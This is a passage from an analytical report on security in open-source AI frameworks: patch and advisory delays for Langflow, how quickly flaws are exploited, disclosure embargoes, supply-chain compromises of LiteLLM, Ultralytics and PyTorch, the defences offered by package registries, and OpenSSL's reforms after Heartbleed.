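| March 17 | The maintainers publish the advisory | 0 |
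| March 18 | First attacks, about 20 hours later | 1 |
| March 20 | CVE record appears | 3 |
| March 26 | JFrog reports that version 1.8.2 is still vulnerable; CISA has by now listed the flaw as exploited | 9 |
| April 13 | Langflow's developers announce version 1.9, with the fix | 27 |

The security company Sysdig recorded the Langflow attacks on decoy servers. No public attack code was available on GitHub when the attacks started, and Sysdig concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure*. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that one attacker stole passwords and access keys within 25 hours of disclosure.

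Sources disagreed about which version users should install to get the fix. SecurityWeek wrote that 1.8.1 contained the patch. The NVD and GitHub's Advisory Database gave 1.8.2, whose release notes also mentioned a fix. The maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0, which had not yet been released when SC Media urged readers to update to it immediately.

In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) showed for JFrog that Langflow 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. They could not find the patch in that version's changes, so they ran a public proof-of-concept exploit against it. The exploit worked on both the PyPI package and the official Docker image. A day earlier, users had asked for a Docker image of 1.8.2 so that they could upgrade, and the maintainers had provided one. After JFrog's report, the maintainers quickly had the GitHub database corrected. OSV's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote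 Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) still linked to 1.8.2 as a fix on April 10, although its text named 1.9.0.

By March 26 the fix was in a nightly build, an automatically built test version of the next release. JFrog confirmed that the fix stopped the attack and advised Langflow users to switch to that build, since no official release was safe. The fix took at least another 18 days to reach an official release.

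The maintainers could have published the fix sooner, in a patch for the 1.8 line. During the attacks, while 1.9.0 was still in testing, they released 1.8.4 with new Windows tests and documentation updates. NewReleases' *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.8.4* lists no security fix, and the OSV record marks every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable. The fix may have depended on new code in 1.9, which would have made a backport difficult.

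Langflow's developers announced the fixed version on April 13, 27 days after disclosure (Langflow, 2026). LMCache's maintainers had taken at most nine days in a similar situation. Some accounts date Langflow's fix to April 14, the date in WingetGUI's *Langflow.Langflow*, a listing of the desktop application for Windows.

The announcement presents 1.9 as a feature release, with a built-in AI assistant and new names for two data types, and does not mention the flaw. Langflow's documentation recommends trying new versions in a separate environment first, in case something breaks. That is sensible advice for a feature release, but following it in April further delayed protection from the flaw. The maintainers handled a later flaw in the same sharing feature better, fixing it in the patch release 1.9.2, according to GitHub's *Langflow* (2026), an advisory of May 27.

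### Whether AI frameworks should offer long-term support

One patch release for the 1.8 line in March would have been enough for Langflow's users, who did not need years of support. A promise to patch the previous line for a month or two after each feature release would cover many such emergencies, and the backports would be relatively easy because the code would still be similar.

Longer support would mainly help organisations that run one model on fixed hardware and have to test every change. It would do much less for people who want new models as they appear. For example, LiteLLM's developers added support for Claude Opus 5 on the day of its release. A long-term line would soon be useless to these people unless it included such additions, which would bring back the new code that others were trying to avoid. PyTorch's developers made version 1.8 a long-term release in 2021 but later gave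 up on the idea.

The work of supporting several release lines also depends on the type of framework. The maintainers of vLLM, an inference framework, build 7 Python packages and 11 Docker images for each release. Releasing a fix for four lines would mean building 28 packages and 44 images and testing them on many kinds of hardware, much of which partner companies lend to the project. LiteLLM, a gateway, and Langflow, an agent builder, mostly pass data between other programs and need far less special hardware. They also hold the keys to other services, so an attacker gains more from breaking into them. Supporting several lines is therefore easier to justify for gateways and agent builders than for inference frameworks.

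Other organisations can do some of the backporting. Debian backports fixes to programs whose developers support only the newest version, and companies sell the same service. vLLM gives operating-system distributors advance notice, which Sidhpurwala announced from a Red Hat address, so they have time to prepare. But people who install vLLM directly from PyPI do not receive a distributor's backports.

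A long-term support line that nobody patches is worse than none, because users stay on it believing they are safe. A team that can maintain only its newest release can at least say so in its security policy and give an end date for each older line. Administrators would then know before an emergency whether to expect a small patch or prepare for a full upgrade.

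## From public advisory to installed fix, and the attacks in between

Many users learn from a scanner that they need a fixed release. A scanner compares the software on their machines with a database of known flaws, so it can warn them only once the database lists the flaw and the versions that contain it.

A project on GitHub can publish an advisory on its own page, and Dependabot sends alerts once GitHub's staff have reviewed it. If the project publishes nothing, GitHub usually imports a record of the flaw from the NVD, which takes it from the CVE list. That route involves more organisations, and any of them can cause a delay.

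### GitHub's two routes

Segal and colleagues compared the two routes for advisories published after June 2022, when GitHub imported the NVD's older entries.

| Days | Project's own advisory | Imported from the NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to GitHub's review, median | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| The same, slowest 5% | 4.5 or more | 146 or more |
| Fixed release to GitHub's review, median | 2 | 28 |
| The same, slowest 10% | 79 or more | 673 or more |

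GitHub's reviewers typically handled an NVD import within a day, so most of the 28-day delay fell between the fixed release and the flaw's publication. During that time, attackers could compare the old code with the new, while Dependabot's users had no alert.

Python projects use the faster route more than most. Projects' own advisories were the source of 36% of reviewed entries for Python packages, compared with 26% across all ecosystems and 13% for Java's Maven packages. This should help users of AI frameworks, which are mostly Python packages, although Segal and colleagues did not count AI projects separately.

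They also modelled the process as a queue, in which the mean time from fixed release to review is

T = 1 / (μ<sub>1</sub> − λ) + p / μ<sub>2</sub>

Here λ is the number of advisories arriving per day, μ<sub>1</sub> is the number GitHub can review per day, p is the share that takes the NVD route, and 1/μ<sub>2</sub> is the average extra delay on that route. With their estimates (λ = 3.413, μ<sub>1</sub> = 3.433, p = 0.474 and μ<sub>2</sub> = 0.006), the first term is 50 days and the second is 79, giving a mean of 129 days. If only 10% of advisories took the NVD route, the mean would fall to about 67 days.

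According to the estimates, a 1% rise in arrivals would exceed GitHub's review capacity, and the queue would grow indefinitely. Arrivals have since risen far more than that. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories from January 1 to September 23, 2026, about four times the daily rate of the previous three years. Yet the mean time from publication to review was about 19 days in a large group of mostly recent advisories, compared with 35 days for those published between July 2022 and August 2025.

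GitHub must therefore have expanded its capacity. The share of advisories on the faster route also rose, from 44% to 80%. But the 19-day figure is probably too low, because the researchers collected only reviewed advisories. They would not have counted a flaw published in early September and still awaiting review on September 23.

### Waiting for a CVE

A flaw cannot reach the NVD until an authorised organisation gives it a CVE, and this step has become slower for some projects. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks. Craig-Wood therefore publishes fixed releases with "CVE-PENDING" in the list of changes.

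From September 17 to October 6, the OpenJS Foundation (2026) paused all security work by the volunteer team that assigns CVEs for JavaScript projects. It blamed burnout from a surge in AI-generated reports. These delays affect older software as much as AI frameworks.

Some flaws never receive a CVE. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the three companies paid researchers who reported flaws in tools that connect AI agents to other software, but did not assign CVEs or publish advisories. Scanners therefore had nothing to report to people still using vulnerable versions.

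### AI flaws missing from the NVD

Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVEs for AI flaws in their huntr data were missing from the NVD. They partly blame NIST, which they say stopped taking in CVEs in 2024. NIST instead describes a backlog of CVEs that its staff had listed but not yet analysed.

If NIST's description is right, the missing entries have two likely explanations. Whoever reserved the CVE numbers may not have published the records, or Ayala and Garcia may have counted unanalysed entries as missing. They do not explain how they checked. They give no figure for other software, so the result does not show that AI flaws are more likely to be missing than flaws in other software.

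The NVD still lists every CVE, but its staff now analyse only priority flaws. They analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST now marks unanalysed entries from before March 1, 2026 as "Not Scheduled", and NIST says it will analyse them only as resources allow. Users can email NIST to request an analysis. In August, NIST also asked the public how to modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

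An unanalysed CVE entry may lack the list of affected products that some scanners use to match a flaw to installed software. A scanner could then miss a vulnerable AI framework even though the CVE is public. Maintainers can largely avoid this by publishing their own advisory on GitHub with the exact package name and affected versions.

### Why users keep old versions

After an alert, someone still has to install the fix. Many developers pin their dependencies, which means listing an exact version of each package so that every installation is identical. Rebuilding the application therefore installs the same vulnerable version until someone edits the list.

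Container images cause a similar delay. An image packages a program with the libraries it needs, so updating PyTorch on the host machine does not change the copy inside the image. Someone has to build a new image, and the administrator then has to download it and restart the service. If the image builds on another team's image, that team may have to update first.

AI frameworks can also be harder to update because they depend on graphics processor software. Each ready-made build of PyTorch for Nvidia hardware targets a particular version of Nvidia's software, which needs a sufficiently recent driver. Other packages contain compiled code that works only with certain PyTorch versions. A vLLM user who needs a fix in PyTorch may therefore have to wait for a compatible vLLM release and then update the driver on machines shared with other teams, whereas a typical curl update requires neither step.

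Lbath and colleagues collected several measurements of how quickly people install fixes, all for software in general:

- In companies, a patch for software on staff computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.
- Silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.
- Software projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their dependencies, and only 3% of the updates broke the build.
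- Organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, according to the telecoms company Verizon.

The 3% figure suggests that fear of breakage is often exaggerated, at least for ordinary dependencies. It may understate the risk for AI frameworks, where an update can build correctly and still slow down a model or change its answers.

Comparable figures for AI frameworks are scarce. Researchers could start with PyPI's download records, which count downloads of each version, and calculate what share of downloads in the weeks after a fix were still of vulnerable versions. But an automated test system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a server installed a year ago appears only once. Researchers would therefore need to check these shares against scans of running servers.

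### Copied code

Updating a package does not fix copies of its code in other projects. Scanners that check package names and versions usually miss these copies, because the projects that contain them do not list the package as a dependency.

In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that several inference frameworks from different companies and research groups contained nearly the same unsafe code, which used Python's pickle module to unpack messages from other machines. Developers had copied some of this code from one framework to another. vLLM's maintainers left a flaw of this kind unpatched in the V0 engine.

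Each project had to find and fix its own copy, and a CVE for one did not warn users of the others. Developers of older software also copy code, but copying is especially tempting for developers of inference frameworks, who are solving the same new problems at the same time under licences that allow reuse. If developers noted in the code where a function came from, maintainers could at least search for copies when the original turns out to be vulnerable.

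### Exposed LiteLLM servers

Some servers remain open to attackers even when they run the newest version. The cloud-security company Wiz examined 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet. In 9.6% of cases, or about 295 servers, anyone could get in with the default master key, `sk-1234`, or with no key at all, according to Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*. Wiz also found problems in LiteLLM itself:

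| Problem | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Default key left in place, or no key set | User's setting | The administrator has to change it |
| A false login gives access to connected tools (CVE-2026-59822) | Defect in the code | Fixed |
| An administrator can run code with full rights over the server (CVE-2026-59821) | Defect in the code | Fixed |
| Everyone is an administrator if no login is set up | Project's default | Fixed, without a CVE |
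| The server forwards requests to any address, which can expose cloud passwords | Intended feature | Unchanged, without a CVE |

The false login worked because LiteLLM accepted both its own keys and tokens from outside services such as GitHub as credentials for connected tools. If a credential failed the check for a LiteLLM key, the program treated it as an outside token and let the request through without verifying the token, so even a single letter worked. The attacker could then use any tool that the administrator had opened to all users, which might include a database or a code repository. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public servers and saw attackers using it on its decoys, and CISA has added it to its list of exploited flaws.

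Using the defects to run code on a server required administrator access, but the settings on the 295 open servers let anyone get that access. Installing the patch prevents attackers from running code this way, but a stranger with the default key can still log in. A scanner that checks only version numbers would report such a server as safe.

The 9.6% figure covers only servers that Wiz could reach from the internet, and some may have been tests or decoys. Wiz did not survey an older type of server for comparison. Still, LiteLLM's maintainers could prevent much of the problem by making the software generate a random key during installation or refuse to start with the default one, much as Redis's developers restricted connections to servers without a password.

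### How soon attacks begin

Two widely cited measurements of attack speed appear to contradict each other. Lbath and colleagues made one using CISA's list, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, made the other.

| | Lbath and colleagues | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | CVE record | Patch |
| End | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | First observed attack |
| Type of average | Median | Mean |
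| Result | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |

A few attacks on flaws that the maintainers did not yet know about can make Mandiant's mean negative even if most attacks begin after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 3, 4, 5 and 13 days after theirs, the mean is −7 days but the median is 4 days.

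Maintainers who are slow to release a patch can also lower Mandiant's figure. Counting from the patch date would put the Langflow attackers nearly four weeks ahead of the fix, although they had learned of the flaw from the maintainers' own advisory.

Most of the fall in Mandiant's estimate had happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI cannot be the main reason, although it may have contributed since then.

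The figures from CISA's list could miss a real acceleration. CISA waits for reliable evidence before listing a flaw, so if attacks began five hours after disclosure instead of two days, the listing date might not change. Lbath and colleagues also included only flaws listed within 90 days of the CVE record. The starting dates may be unreliable too, because MITRE has acknowledged wrong publication times in 87% of its recent CVE records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An error of a day or two would matter when the median is only 2 to 5 days.

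Two other measures do not show faster attacks either. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure had stayed flat. In 2026, public attack code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues conclude that attacks have not noticeably sped up, but caution that attackers may be using AI in ways the public records do not capture.

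### Quick attacks on AI tools

Reports about single AI tools seem more alarming. Attackers tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a notebook for writing and running Python code, nine hours after its advisory came out, although nobody had published attack code. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes agents that targeted MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. The agents took 11 minutes to find an unknown flaw, so that time cannot be compared with the delay between an advisory and an attack.

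The marimo and Langflow figures come from Sysdig, which sells security products and has a reason to publicise fast attacks. Few companies would publicise a case where attackers ignored an AI tool for months. Fast attacks are also common in other software. In each year from 2022 to 2026, 24 to 30% of the flaws studied by Lbath and colleagues were listed by CISA on or before the day of their CVE record.

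AI tools could still be unusually attractive targets, because many are reachable from the internet and hold keys to paid services. To test this, researchers could take every flaw from one year that let outsiders run code without logging in, put decoys of both AI and older server software online, and count the attacks on each within 30 days. The known cases show that administrators of an exposed AI tool may have less than a day to react, but without such a test it is unclear whether this is typical.

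### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo is the period during which maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that AI agents have made embargoes ineffective. Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web traffic, that let a crafted address reach files outside the permitted folder.

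He told his own AI agent roughly what kind of problem to look for. It found several related issues and wrote a working attack in under a minute. He then posted the proposed fix publicly so others could check it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw.

Keeping a flaw's details secret protects users only if attackers need those details. Madhavapeddy argues that an AI agent needs only a hint about where to look, which could come from a mailing-list question or an odd change to the code. He cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them.

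His conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. A CVE description contains much more detail than a rumour, so the experiment mainly shows that published details help attackers. His own agent did succeed with a vague hint, but that was one flaw of a very common type. The requests to his website arrived after he had posted the fix, when the embargo was effectively over. Automated programs also probe websites for this type of flaw all the time, so a clear rise above the usual number of requests would be more convincing.

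A flaw in PHP, the long-established language behind WordPress and many other websites, is a better example of a failed embargo. Wiz reported it on August 24, 2026, and the PHP team published the fix on October 21, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). Lbath and colleagues write that three parties reported the flaw within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. The PHP team took 28 of the 58 days between report and fix to acknowledge Wiz's report, so faster triage might have avoided much of the risk.

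A rough calculation shows why a shorter embargo may be better than none. At the older estimate that others rediscover 5.7% of secret flaws each year, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If AI raised the rate of rediscovery tenfold, the chance would be about 13% over 90 days but only about 1% over a week. The tenfold increase is invented, and the true increase could be much higher for flaws that several AI tools find easily.

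Willison agrees that open-source projects need new procedures, and Schneier (2026) relayed the argument on his security blog in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's remedy as faster patching and releases. Craig-Wood's experience with rclone shows how hard that is for a small team. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, about three quarters of which contained something worth investigating.

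Faster releases also do not guarantee faster installation. Madhavapeddy points out that Google can send small updates directly to Chrome's users, whereas OCaml's maintainers do not control the machines that run their software. The maintainers of most AI frameworks also lack that control.

curl's maintainers, who now handle minor flaws in public, mark each possible flaw with the label `vuln:ASSESS` and invite anyone to comment on it, as Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains. Attackers can search for the same label, which is one reason to keep the more severe flaws private.

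Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, writes that more projects are opening a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that researchers are using it at record scale. As Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* explains, a private report leaves no public trace when it arrives, so the first public clue may well come from the maintainers when they post the fix.

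Maintainers can therefore keep embargoes and still reduce the risk by testing a serious fix in private, then publishing the code, the release and the advisory together. This matters most for projects such as vLLM, whose fixes may otherwise be visible in the public code before the next scheduled release.

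## Protecting the release process from tampering

Installing an update quickly protects users only if the package contains what the maintainers meant to publish. An attacker who tampers with the release process can put malicious code into an official package even if the source code the maintainers reviewed is sound. The people who install updates fastest then receive the malicious code first.

### From source code to installed package

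Maintainers keep their code in a source repository, usually on GitHub. A build service such as GitHub Actions turns the code into a package and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI, using credentials that show it has permission. The user's installer then downloads the package. An attacker can interfere at each link:

| Link | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|
| Source repository | The code, or the rules on who may change it and who must approve |
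| Build service | The build instructions, or the outside tools that run during a build |
| Publishing credentials | Nothing in the code, but a stolen credential allows direct uploads to the registry |
| Package registry | Which package a familiar name refers to |
| User's installer | Where it looks for packages and which version it picks |

Reviewing source code helps protect only the first link in the release chain, and a trusted maintainer can get around the review, as in the xz backdoor of 2024. The links also depend on each other, because build services often hold publishing credentials that a malicious tool can steal if it runs during a build.

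### Attacks on AI packages from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, an attacker exploited the way people installed PyTorch's nightly test builds. The Linux builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker registered the unclaimed name on PyPI, and pip, Python's standard installer, installed the attacker's copy instead. That copy was available from December 25 to 30 and sent private files to the attacker. PyTorch's developers learned of it on December 30, then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

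Two years later, attackers got into the build service of Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* calls the method script injection, in which a build service runs an outsider's text as a command. The project's own workflow then published a version containing a hidden cryptocurrency miner, which stayed up for about 12 hours until users complained and it was removed. The developers' replacement also contained the miner and stayed up for about an hour. They repaired the workflow, but two days later the attacker uploaded two more bad versions with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

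The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 started in another project, the security scanner Trivy. According to Trend Micro, attackers stole a Trivy access token in late February. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, began replacing its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19, they used still-valid credentials to replace existing releases of Trivy's GitHub component with malicious code.

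LiteLLM's build service downloaded the latest release of the Trivy security scanner without checking which version it was getting. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists two further causes: every build step ran in the same environment, and long-lived publishing credentials were stored there. The malicious scanner could therefore read those credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on March 24, without touching its source code or normal release process.

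A developer named McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM after his computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware kept starting new copies of itself by mistake. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Sources disagree about how long the March versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible because people normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute. At that rate, installations of all versions together would total no more than about 80,000 in 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack may have exposed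 credentials at more than 2,500 organisations.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, as LiteLLM put it. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack back almost five months:

1. On May 27, someone at the company put a file containing the master key to an internal agent platform in a public repository. Staff removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
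2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This gave the attacker control of every repository.
3. The attacker ran jobs on the build service to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. With the owner's token, the attacker switched off the protections on the release repository and made the release job fetch malicious code.
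5. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes and on Docker Hub, a registry for container images, for 2 hours and 33 minutes. These times come from *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum that credits the security company Upwind with the first report. Removal from Docker Hub took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Park notes that automated copies inflate this number, so it does not equal the number of infected machines.

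The public source code was clean this time too. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the published source package did not match the GitHub commit labelled as that release. An automatic comparison could have detected the mismatch. But LiteLLM's legitimate releases also differed slightly from the public code, so the same check would have flagged them until someone configured it to allow the expected differences.

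### Why it happened twice

After March, LiteLLM separated its tests from its release process, stopped using long-lived credentials for PyPI, made its Docker release tags unchangeable and began signing its images. These measures closed the route the March attackers had used. In October the attacker controlled the release job and did not need a PyPI credential, because PyPI accepted whatever that job sent.

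Both attacks involved the simpler mistake of leaving a working credential in place after learning of a leak. Aqua Security did this in March, and LiteLLM did it in October. The second wave of Ultralytics releases had the same cause. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, lists unreplaced credentials, long-lived tokens and unpinned tools among the "avoidable mistakes" behind the March attack.

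LiteLLM had also just weakened one safeguard. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, to publish fixes and backports more often, the company let any two engineers start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the approval rule anyway, though that would have left more traces in the logs. The change shows a risk of supporting several release lines, since every extra release needs an approval and a team in a hurry may simplify the procedure.

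A stricter approval rule on GitHub would not solve the problem if the organisation's owner can switch it off. The final approval would have to happen somewhere the owner's GitHub token cannot access, such as the registry. LiteLLM could also have limited the damage by giving its experimental agent platform a token limited to a few repositories instead of one with full control.

### Whether attackers single out AI packages

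Attackers have done the same to packages unrelated to AI. In September 2025, attackers used a fake support email to trick the maintainer of chalk and debug, two small JavaScript packages, into giving them his npm login. They then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments and were available for about two hours. The security company Aikido noticed them, and GitHub, which owns npm, then announced stricter rules for logins and publishing tokens.

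Larger campaigns have hit both kinds of software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March attackers from Trivy to npm packages, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM. Three days later they compromised telnyx, a Python package for a phone and messaging service, and its malicious versions stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes. In May 2026, attackers in another campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm but only two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack. One of the two PyPI packages was the AI company Mistral's library.

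The March attackers collected credentials from build services that ran a malicious scanner, and LiteLLM's was one of these, so they may not have picked LiteLLM because it was an AI tool. The October attacker was more clearly interested in AI. Jensen and Wang found that this attacker mainly searched LiteLLM's internal systems for keys to AI models. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which models they could reach. Criminals can use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense.

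Gateways hold many such keys, but PyPI packages for cloud services or payments can also run on machines that hold many valuable credentials. Four well-known incidents are too few to show that AI packages suffer more attacks than other packages with similar downloads and access. A fair count would also treat a campaign such as the one in March as a single event, since one stolen credential often leads to the theft of another.

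### What the registries' defences stop

Registries have introduced four main defences. Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password, would not have stopped any of the four attacks on AI packages. The table shows how the other three would probably have worked against each:

| Attack | Trusted publishing, with old tokens deleted | Users check provenance records | Three-day delay |
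|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, December 2022 | No | Yes, but PyPI had none until 2024 | Only for the first three days |
| Ultralytics, first two versions | No | No | Yes |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, if earlier releases had them | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No | No | Yes |

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024. This protects against a stolen password but not a stolen upload token, because programs that upload packages use a token instead of logging in. The GitHub token stolen from LiteLLM's owner came from a login that had already passed the two-factor check, so GitHub did not require another check, even for sensitive changes. A fake website can also collect a one-time code and use it immediately, as happened to the maintainer of chalk. PyPI recommends hardware keys, which do not work on a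 fake site.

Trusted publishing lets maintainers release packages without storing a permanent upload token. They tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish their package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns an upload token that expires within minutes, so an attacker who steals the token has very little time to use it. But the check doesn't show whether the maintainers or an attacker started the workflow.

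In October, the tokens of the organisation owner and two engineers were enough for LiteLLM's attacker to start the release process. PyPI advises projects to require a person's approval before each release, but this protects users only if the attacker has not also stolen the approver's identity.

A provenance record, which PyPI calls an attestation, is a signed statement of which repository and workflow produced a file. It can reveal that someone uploaded a package by another route, as happened in March. But it does not show that the code is safe; the October release, for example, came from the genuine workflow.

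LiteLLM has since changed how it signs container images. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust signatures from the old key only on images published before the October attack. The company replaced that key on October 23 and stopped using a stored key on November 15. Each release now gets a short-lived certificate tied to the release workflow, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no stored key to steal, and the log makes it harder to sign an image secretly. But an attacker who can alter the release workflow, as happened in October, would still get a valid signature.

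Signatures also help only users who check them. On Kubernetes, administrators can install a tool that rejects images without LiteLLM's signature. Amazon's cloud has no built-in check for this type of signature, and Google's Binary Authorization cannot verify the new keyless kind, so customers there have to add their own check.

Cooldowns, or delays before installation, don't depend on who published a package. The user tells the installer to ignore versions less than, say, three days old, which gives researchers time to find malware and the registry time to remove it. The installer uv already supported this in March 2026, and PyPI expected pip to add a similar setting in April. All the malicious packages described here except PyTorch's were gone in less than a day.

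Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes, and attackers exploited Langflow within 20 hours of its advisory. Dependabot and a similar service, Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default, which solves much of the problem for projects that use them. Waiting also protects users only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. McMahon noticed the March attack because he had installed the new version straight away. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend on the companies and volunteers who scan new packages.

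Developers who pin their dependencies can also record checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. The installer then rejects any file that does not match its recorded checksum. PyPI estimated from the download rate during the March attack that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. The attack did not affect users of the official Docker image because LiteLLM had fixed the versions inside it. In October the image itself was malicious, and so was anything users fetched under the label "latest".

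### How widely projects use them

PyPI requires two-factor login for all projects that publish there, but the other defences are optional. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects had set up trusted publishing, and about a fifth of newly uploaded files came through it, while the rest still arrived by older methods. About 17% of uploads that year included an attestation. Projects that publish more often count for more in these shares.

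Leading AI packages also vary. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing when attackers struck in 2024. LiteLLM adopted it after the March attack, as did telnyx, a non-AI package. In 2025, LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, used trusted publishing but had turned attestations off, while OpenAI's Python library still relied on a stored token.

Anyone can check a package's current practice on PyPI, where each file's details show whether it was uploaded through trusted publishing and whether it has an attestation. The details do not show who can change the release workflow or whether old tokens still work. A user would have to ask the maintainers about these weaknesses, which were the ones that mattered most at LiteLLM and Ultralytics.

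## What earlier ecosystems changed after their failures, and what AI projects have adopted

Package registries tightened their login and publishing rules after attackers exploited the old ones. Maintainers of older software also adopted many of their other safeguards after failures such as Heartbleed in 2014, Log4j in 2021 and the xz backdoor in 2024. AI projects can copy those safeguards before they suffer similar failures, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

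### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a missing length check in OpenSSL. A computer connected to a server could send it a short message and ask for the same message back, to confirm that the connection still worked. If an attacker claimed that the message was longer than it was, OpenSSL returned the message along with whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's private key. The flaw became public on April 7, 2014, when OpenSSL released a fixed version. It had been present since version 1.0.1, released 754 days earlier, on March 14, 2012. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that Heartbleed affected 24 to 55% of popular websites that used encryption.

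Few people maintained this code. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counted 11 developers, one of them full-time, while Walden writes that none were full-time. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, which ACM Queue calculated would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. The team had no policy for handling vulnerabilities and no release plan, and almost 1,500 reported issues were still open.

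The project was short of qualified developers as well as money. Steve Marquess, who handled its commercial work, described its finances in an essay that Zeus News linked to. The project charged $250 an hour for consulting and had about $100,000 in signed contracts, or about 400 hours of work, that no qualified developer was free to do.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative within three weeks of the disclosure. Its 17 corporate backers included Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Linux Foundation, 2014). They had committed $5.4 million by the end of May (Internet News, *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*, 2014). The initiative paid two people to work on OpenSSL full-time for three years and funded a security audit. Other donations paid for two more developers.

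The new team then changed how it worked:

- In June 2014 it published a list of its own problems, including unreviewed code and bug reports that had been open for years.
- From July 2014, a core member had to approve every change. A 2017 rule raised this to two people.
- In December 2014 it adopted an end date for each release line and a written policy for handling vulnerabilities.
- In February 2015 it reformatted the entire code in one style and began a large clean-up. Developers deleted 315 files in the 25 months after Heartbleed, many of them for obsolete systems and insecure protocols.
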